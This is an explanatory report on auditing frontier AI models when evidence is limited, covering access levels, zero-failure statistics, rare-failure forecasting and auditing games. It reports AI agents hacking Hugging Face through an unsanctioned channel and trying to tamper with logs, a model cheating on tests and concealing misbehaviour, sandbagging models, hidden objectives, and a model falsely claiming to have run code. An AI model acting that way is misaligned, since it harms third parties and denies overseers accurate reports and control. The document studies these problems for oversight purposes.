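# AI oversight when strong evidence about a model is missing

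## What is strong evidence about an AI model, and why is it sometimes missing?

AI oversight means checking whether AI models are safe enough for their planned uses. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models that write software, run experiments and act on computers with little supervision, and someone has to judge what each new model might do. The evidence for that judgement varies greatly in strength. Test scores show how a model behaved on particular tasks under particular conditions. A model's internal workings, or a full record of what it has done inside the company, can show much more, but outsiders seldom see either.

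An auditor might have three weeks, an API key (a credential for sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs) and a few pages of written assurances from the developer to decide whether a model is safe to release. Real evaluations are much like this. In November 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It ran the model on software tasks, read the reasoning the model wrote out along the way, and relied on several developer statements, which are factual claims from the developer that an auditor accepts without checking. OpenAI stated, for instance, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said it assumed these statements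 were true. It also did not decide whether the model was safe overall. It found low risk on two specific dangers, and did not assess misuse or whether the model's aims matched its developer's.

Such statements from OpenAI, given in answer to an "assurance checklist", made METR more confident that its measurements of an earlier model, GPT-5, were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That evaluation lasted three weeks, which is long for the field. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, gives the UK AI Security Institute's testing window for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as three working days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less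 can often find only the obvious flaws, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### Safety case, audit and release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts, and have since spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument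 is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

METR did not present its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a safety case, but it has the same parts. The claim was that models on OpenAI's current trend were unlikely, over the following six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep themselves running outside human control. The evidence was the model's record on 170 tasks, from which METR estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. To connect the two, METR projected the past trend forward on pessimistic assumptions and got 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then allowed a margin up to 20 hours and judged that even a model at that level would be too unreliable to cause either danger. This argument depends on the developer statements, because if the model had been holding back during the tests, the starting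 figure would be too low and every later step would carry the error. Safety engineers call such a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case a defeater.

An audit is an independent party's assessment of a developer's claims, systems or practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide this work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company. Running tests is only part of an audit, because the auditor must also judge whether the resulting observations are adequate for the conclusion and state the limits of that judgement. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* for audits of how AI systems perform under changed conditions.

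The release decision belongs to whoever puts the model into use, usually the company that built it. That company doesn't have to wait for an auditor's verdict unless a law or a contract requires it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, a testing organisation that had early access but expected the experiments it wanted to run to take a significant amount of time. In a risk report published that month, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from this model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the model may still be as safe as Anthropic believes. Brundage and colleagues also point to the pressure on internal safety teams to sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

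### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can find out depends first on access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took three categories of access from software testing and added a fourth, for information about the model that does not come from the model itself.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
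|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Run test sets; write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour; search for such prompts by automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or raw written reasoning | Estimate more precisely how often a behaviour would occur; read the reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance |
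| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal activity, to inspect and modify | Compute the inputs most likely to make the model fail; study what it represents internally; train it further to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and used the model: training data, documents, internal tests, staff | Trace a fault to its source; aim tests at what the developer left untested; judge the safeguards |

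The boundaries between these types of access are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues list the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, under black-box access. It fits better under grey-box access, because an auditor who reads the reasoning learns something about how the model reached its answer that the answer alone may not reveal. By that standard, METR had grey-box access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a small amount of outside-the-box access through OpenAI's statements.

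Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Some have since had more. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had involved.

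### Three kinds of strong evidence

Behavioural evidence comes only from what a model does when somebody tests or uses it, and it leaves some doubts unresolved no matter how much an auditor collects. Three other kinds of evidence can resolve some of these doubts.

One source of strong evidence is the model's internals. A prompt that provokes bad behaviour proves that the behaviour is possible, but prompts that provoke none don't show how the model would respond to others. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without extra assumptions. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by shading its answers to suit their politics. An auditor without access to the internals can only compare the answers the model gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. With access, the auditor can train a simple classifier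 to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers this way, even in conversations nobody tried. Casper and colleagues add that such methods are imperfect.

Complete and trustworthy logs are another kind of strong evidence. They record what a model did in training, in tests and in everyday work inside the company, in situations that nobody had staged for an auditor. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it drew some reassurance from the incidents that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught, including cases where the model concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably also catch something worse. That inference depends on the monitoring records, and if they are incomplete, the recorded incidents may be only the ones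 that were easiest to catch. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether it has, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Strong evidence also includes proof of which weights the auditor tested, because without it even an excellent evaluation may describe a model that nobody will use. An API returns text, which doesn't show which version of the model produced it. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe what the company releases. Lee and colleagues observe that businesses that build products on another company's model have the same problem after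 release, because the supplier may update the model without notice.

### Four reasons for a gap

Auditors often have none of the three. The remedy depends on why.

Sometimes the developer has the evidence and withholds it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents spent several days coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covers what happened before and after, but the investigators did not check that part of the account. A developer can also control which conclusions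 outside evaluators publish. OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says the company's review changed none of them, but it also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold evidence about a model. For example, they keep back details of how it might help someone make a biological weapon, because publishing them could help people who want to build one. But because this evidence already exists, an auditor can negotiate access to it, and other industries have worked out terms for doing so, such as on-site inspection, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts.

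Negotiating for evidence doesn't help if nobody recorded it. For example, if a developer lets a model run jobs on servers that its monitoring does not cover, it will have no monitoring records to show an auditor who asks six months later what the model did there. The history of a whole project can also go unrecorded. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to start at release, whereas in established safety engineering the document begins with the design and collects the reasons for each decision as people make it. A team that kept no such record can write a plausible account afterwards, but that is weaker evidence. Experiments can recover some of what was lost. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability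 to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Such experiments show what a model tends to do but can't establish what it did on the day in question, so the practical answer is to start recording now.

These two gaps can look the same from outside, because an auditor who is told "we do not have that" cannot easily tell whether it is true.

Other evidence is missing because no method can yet produce it. Researchers have worked out in detail how neural networks carry out some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that doing the same for a large model was an open problem. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by how much confidence they can give, judged in January 2026 that their top two grades were not yet feasible. The highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Pressing a developer for such evidence achieves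 nothing, and lacking it is not a sign of how candid the developer is, because every competitor lacks it too. The remedy is either research or a more modest claim that does not need the missing evidence.

Finally, an auditor may have evidence but no longer trust it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup, in some cases by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR was estimating the length of task the model could complete half the time, and the result depended on how it treated the cheating attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, which is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It instead used the long-term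 trend in AI abilities and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Logs can also become untrustworthy. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face hack, reports that the agents there tried to tamper with the logs. An auditor in this position needs a separate source to check against, because more of the same data will not help. METR's replacement evidence came partly from the company it was evaluating.

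### Two simple policies

An auditor has two easy ways to handle missing evidence. The auditor can judge the model on what is available, counting the gaps neither for nor against it, or refuse to support any release that lacks internals, complete logs and proof of the weights.

Under the neutral policy, the auditor with three weeks and an API key approves the model if there are no problems in the test results. Feakins and colleagues object to counting a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are a small part of the case. The policy also creates a bad incentive, since a developer who suspects that the logs contain something embarrassing loses nothing by withholding them.

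Refusal creates the right incentives when a developer is withholding evidence it could show. But refusing in every case would require evidence that sometimes nobody can produce, so it would block releases regardless of how cautious the company is or how much the model's abilities have grown. It would also make little use of what limited testing finds. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed.

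## What does a run of clean tests prove?

Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 tasks and it fails none. The model passes under the neutral policy. The auditor can use simple arithmetic to work out how low a failure rate this result supports, as long as the tests meet a few conditions that tests of language models often don't.

### The zero-failure bound

If a model has probability p of failing each task, and the tasks are independent, it passes all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this probability falls slowly as n grows. A model that fails one task in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 tasks.

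To turn a clean run into an upper limit, the auditor asks how high p would have to be for such a run to be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n clean tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A model used 10 million times could therefore fail about 10,000 times without contradicting the test results.

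| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 295,000 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

For 90% confidence, an auditor replaces 0.05 with 0.1. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to software controlling simulated robots and states that 45 clean runs are enough to support a failure rate of at most 5%. At 95% confidence, a single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000.

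The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than one in 20 such runs of tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing.

Clean tests are good evidence against common failures. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight published test sets that Kaur examined have at least that many. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Small improvements are even harder to detect. On 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean run, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean run barely helps to tell them apart.

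Developers also usually run a test more than once. They find a failure, fix it and start again, which gives a bad model several chances at a clean run. A model that fails one task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks cleanly. If the fixes don't work and the developer repeats the whole test up to 14 times, the chance of at least one clean run is about even. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound suits repeated testing because it stays valid however often the developer looks at the results before deciding to stop. It doesn't cover the kinds of failure already seen, so the developer still has to show that the fixes for those work.

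### How the assumptions fail for language models

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. But people often write test prompts in families from a single template, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others in its family. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. On that approximation, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on failures in 10 million uses rises from 10,000 to 34,000.

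Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early model, on 328 prompts, it sampled five responses to each and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates that the rate per prompt was between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems in other companies' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. A Gemini report from Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with more attempts for harder challenges. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. When a company reports "0%" with no denominator,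 the true count may not be zero, because the figure may be rounded.

The tests must also resemble real use, because a clean result on one population of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless the auditor has some reason to connect the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary use. The test sets may be much closer to what attackers type, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. Even perfectly realistic prompts would not be enough if the model could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

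Finally, the result depends on the grader noticing failures. If a grader catches only half of them, 3,000 clean tests count as only 1,500, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Many testers now use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues extend their method to this case by checking some of the model's grades against reliable ones, which keeps the guarantee valid. But this helps only where reliable grades exist, and for long tasks even experts may be unsure what counts as a failure, as METR was with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts.

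### The limit known from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

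Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Language models partly resemble this exception, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but customers can also run many copies. With more than a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. The rule of three requires 300,000 clean runs to support a reliability of 99.999%, and Kim, Gu and colleagues say in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating such rare failures precisely takes a prohibitive number of runs.

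Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. This observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before expecting a billion more. Less testing would be enough only for someone who already had a strong belief that the program was reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini looked for something that could justify that belief.

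A run of clean tests proves little. If a development method has produced ten reliable programs out of ten, someone who started with no opinion of the method should give the next program only an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of being reliable. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults turn up first. In one military-style control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each fix may also introduce a new fault. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the hardest requirements would need.

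British nuclear regulators dealt with this through guidelines that never let a safety assessment assume critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any greater safety had to come from separate protective systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

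### When the dangerous inputs are rare only in tests

Most of these calculations assume that tests look like real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies what happens when they don't. Imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that give identical answers except on certain inputs, called the trigger. Nobody needs to have planted it. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that engineers tested mostly without snow, and whose owner lives in a snowy region. The argument uses four quantities:

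- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of inputs in real use that contain it.
- L is how much more harm the unsafe model does on an input with the trigger than on one without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test inputs.

In real use, the unsafe model causes at least δL more harm on average than the safe one. An evaluator who wants to know the risk has to detect this difference.

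A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, and in that case the evaluator sees exactly what a safe model would have produced. The two models' true risks are at least δL apart, so whatever figure the evaluator reports must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof gives away another factor of two and concludes that, for at least one of the models, the average error is at least

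(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million but in one real input in a hundred, and the unsafe model always does maximum harm when the trigger appears. After 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.0025, a quarter of the true difference of 0.01. Running 100,000 tests instead lowers the bound by only about a tenth.

If each test has a probability ε of containing the trigger, the evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to have a probability of 1 − η of meeting it at least once. For a one-in-a-million trigger and a probability of 95%, that is about 3 million tests, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tests.

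An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in the light of earlier answers. To remove this advantage, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that any input has the same chance ε of containing it, however cleverly the evaluator chooses. The average error in the worst case is then at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has ε in place of δ. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed error is less than one in four million, so the theorem does not show that a skilled tester would miss a large risk. To get a trigger that is common in real use but that an adaptive evaluator cannot feasibly find, Srivastava has to assume that whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds a cryptographic secret.

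### Does looking inside solve the problem?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for white-box evaluators. They use a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an input contains the trigger. If the probe is good enough, a manageable number of samples gives an accurate estimate of the risk in real use. The required number is 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η), where r is the acceptable error and γ measures the probe's quality, from just above 0 for a nearly useless probe to 1 for a perfect one.

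But Srivastava lets the white-box evaluator both see the model's internals and sample inputs from real use, while the black-box evaluators can do neither. If a probe is right 90% of the time both when the trigger is present and when it is absent (γ = 0.8), the formula gives about 62,000 samples from real use, and as many from the tests, for an acceptable error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%. A black-box evaluator with samples from real use could run the model on them, grade the results and take the average. By the same standard inequality that Srivastava uses in the proof, about 740 samples would be enough. Both figures are upper limits on what an evaluator needs, so they don't show that black-box testing is better. They do show that access to internals alone cannot explain the advantage in the theorem, since the samples from real use would have been enough without it.

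The result also assumes that a good probe already exists, with known error rates. An evaluator who has never seen the trigger would have trouble building one or measuring its accuracy. The proof has a gap too, because it treats every test sample as informative about how much harm the model does on triggered inputs. If the trigger appears in one test input in a million, 62,000 test samples will probably not contain it.

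Srivastava's lower bounds are worst-case theorems. They show that some possible models would defeat black-box testing, so passing the tests cannot by itself guarantee that a model is safe. An auditor also needs a reason to think that the model in question is not one of them. The theorems do not show how common such models are, and Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The theorems also assume that the unsafe model behaves perfectly when its trigger is absent. Ordinary models often show more signs of a problem, for example by coming close to failing before they actually fail.

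### Estimating failures too rare to see

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses in a hundred attempts may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. They measure the probability of a bad answer for each test prompt and put the probabilities on a scale on which the highest ones tend to follow a straight line. They then fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to the much larger number of prompts that the model will receive in use.

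Researchers tested such forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors when deciding whether to release a model, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasting methods that can penalise them more heavily.

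Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set only eight times as big. One cause is inputs that are too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to turn up in deployment. If a model behaves very differently on rare inputs, in ways that can't be inferred from common ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to predict, which reduced the squared forecast error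 by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A developer could do this, but an outside auditor usually couldn't.

Other methods use importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and reweighting them to match the original. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also found that importance sampling beat plain sampling, though only on small models.

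Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, gave the example of a model that might insult users with either of two words. If the altered version uses only one of them more often, the method will miss the other and greatly underestimate the rate of insults. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and concentrate on the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity.

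These sampling methods need access to the model's internals, but the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues needs less access. Its more efficient version uses output probabilities, which require grey-box access. A black-box auditor can estimate the same probabilities by asking each question many times, but Jones and colleagues needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or a million in all.

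A black-box auditor can also search skilfully for failures instead of sampling more prompts. Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found something in an unsafe model and probably not in an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. When the question is whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, passive testing would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. A campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. To learn the 90% figure, the auditor would have to run the same campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models,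 but almost none publish how often their tests succeed against them.

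## How much do auditors lose when they cannot see inside the model?

Several research groups have planted flaws in models and measured how often auditors who did not know what was wrong could find them. Some gave the auditors different kinds of access. In some of these experiments, auditors did much better when they could train the model further. Tools for reading the model's internal activity often helped little and sometimes misled them.

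### What auditors do with internal access

A black-box auditor looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave has to try one, read the answer and guess at a better one. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and use them to choose the next prompt. Casper and colleagues argue that gradient-based searches are more efficient and find unusual failures more reliably. Auditors can therefore be more confident in a model when these searches find no failures than when only black-box attacks have been tried.

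Internal access also lets an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a model to block dangerous requests. A black-box auditor sees refusals but cannot tell whether the model would have refused without the filter, so the audit does not show what would happen if somebody bypassed it.

Auditors can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples they choose. A few examples of a task done properly can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't show, whereas teaching that ability from scratch would take many more.

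Finally, an auditor can try to read the model's internal activity. A probe tests for one thing that the auditor has chosen in advance, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into many features without the auditor having to choose what to look for. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers label each one by looking at the text that activates it. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce a written description of the activity. One language model turns the activity into text, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

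### Training a model to find out what it hides

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that pursued high scores from its training process and hid this. Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but features from a sparse autoencoder could. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

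*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that conceal what they can do. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a secret signal was present. The other three were honest, which made the game harder, and the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes for deception, but they could not train the models.

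The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model it would have deployed was one of the two sandbaggers. The team had relied mainly on prompts meant to improve performance, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models, but often they didn't. The probes did better, giving clearly raised deception scores for the sandbagger that the team cleared. But they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the team had no convincing way to check the probes, so it gave them little weight.

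In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The sandbagger it had cleared improved sharply on several tests after training on a single worked example, and the team reversed its verdict. It also withdrew its accusation against one of the honest models. But the team ran out of time to train the other sandbagger on the one kind of task where that model was underperforming, and dropped its correct suspicion. It finished with two of five verdicts right. When Taylor and colleagues trained the second sandbagger on that task after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

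Training on one example brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It was less reliable for telling which models had been sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. It can also exaggerate how much a model was hiding, since training raised the second sandbagger's score by far more than the 13 points gained from the secret signal. These limitations don't matter for many audits. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack can measure its ability after training without settling whether it was holding back before.

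The game is limited evidence because it had one blue team and the red team trained the models directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance trained in this way may be easier to undo than underperformance a model arrives at through its own reasoning. The results also depended heavily on how difficult the models were. In a trial round with simpler models, the blue team used only black-box methods, caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models.

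Training can also test for a tendency rather than an ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already behaves this way in some rare situation picks up the behaviour sooner than one that never does. They built five pairs of models, with one model in each pair misbehaving only in a particular context. Ten black-box attacks drew the behaviour out of both models at rates too similar to tell them apart, but limited training distinguished the models in all five pairs.

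The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on examples of this, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as it did after full training. For two other behaviours that the model was not known to have, the figure was zero. An auditor using this method needs to guess which behaviour to test for and have something to compare the result with, but doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

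Auditors can do this training without seeing the weights. OpenAI and others already offer fine-tuning through an API, where a customer sends examples and then queries the resulting model. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt these services for audits. A developer could therefore give auditors one of the most useful parts of white-box access without showing anyone its weights.

### Reading the model's internal activity

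The largest comparison of auditing tools so far gives little support to the idea that seeing inside a model is always better. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours ranged from flattering the user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which could chat with the target and in most set-ups had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model.

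| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that the model continues as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that fix the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

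The white-box tools helped only on the models that were easiest to audit, where five of them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four points. In the hardest group of models, no tool, including the black-box ones, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

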